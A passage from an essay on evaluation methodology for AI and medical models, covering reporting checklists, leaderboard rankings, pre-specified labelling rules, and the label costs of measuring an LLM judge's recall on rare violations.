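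Metrics Reloaded, a 2024 framework by Maier-Hein and colleagues for medical image analysis, recommends metrics based on researchers' descriptions of their problem, including how rare the classes are and which errors matter most. Jaspers and colleagues followed it in their cancer-detection competition. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the abnormal images 1,000 times, but kept all of the roughly 23,000 normal images each time. The intervals therefore include the uncertainty from having few abnormal images, but not from the choice of normal ones.

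Newer checklists deal with language models directly. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models, and FLAIR, a similar one for radiology. It also recommends publishing the prompts given to a model judge. Fiedler asks authors to say what source of randomness each confidence interval covers, and whether they measured the judge's error rates separately for each model. Bin Safi's eight-item list includes the count of every label, the exact grading instructions and how often a grader contradicts itself on repeated attempts.

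Publishing a checklist may not change much on its own. Language-processing conferences introduced one in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined whether it affected how fully papers described their human annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it did not jump substantially in 2022, and progress slowed afterwards. The study cannot show what would have happened without the checklist, but it gives little reason to expect quick results from another one.

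### Objections to the rules

Leaderboards need a single number to sort by, but they can also publish the counts so that readers can re-rank entries by another metric. Madeyski and colleagues suggest testing whether a ranking stays the same across a range of plausible error weights. If it does, the choice of weight hardly matters; otherwise, the leaderboard's maintainers have to state which use it is for. Reward models need separate rankings for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and a ranking for reinforcement learning may be valid for only one policy.

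Reporting many metrics also gives authors more chances to emphasize a flattering one. Choosing the main metric in advance limits this, and a confusion table lets readers check the alternatives. Madeyski and colleagues themselves advise against listing many metrics without interpreting them, since the metrics all come from the same four counts.

However, the labels can change even when the metric is chosen in advance. After Claude Opus 5 had graded one set of responses, Bin Safi made three more decisions about how to apply the grading rules. Together, these raised the share of responses counted as non-refusals from 42% to 59%, though the responses and the formula stayed the same. An advance plan therefore needs to cover the labelling instructions as well.

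The most serious objection is that rare positives take many labels to find. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses are violations, and a judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.06. About 12% of the responses it marks will be real violations, so labelling a few hundred of them is enough for a useful estimate of precision. Measuring recall takes far more labels, because only about one in 470 unmarked responses is a missed violation. Finding 20 of these would take more than 9,000 labels.

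*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes combining a judge's labels for many items with human labels for a planned sample, rather than testing the judge once and then relying on it alone. Researchers calculate beforehand how many labels of each kind they need. This can reduce the cost of estimating an average score or a violation rate, but it cannot reveal what kinds of violation the judge misses unless the human sample contains some of them.

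Oversampling likely positives and reweighting the results also saves labels, but it makes the estimates less precise. Bin Safi's two human samples contained 99 and 89 rated responses, but after weighting they were only as informative as simple random samples of 59 and 33. For very rare violations, nobody has found a way to measure recall accurately without either many human labels or a reliable method for finding the violations the judge misses.
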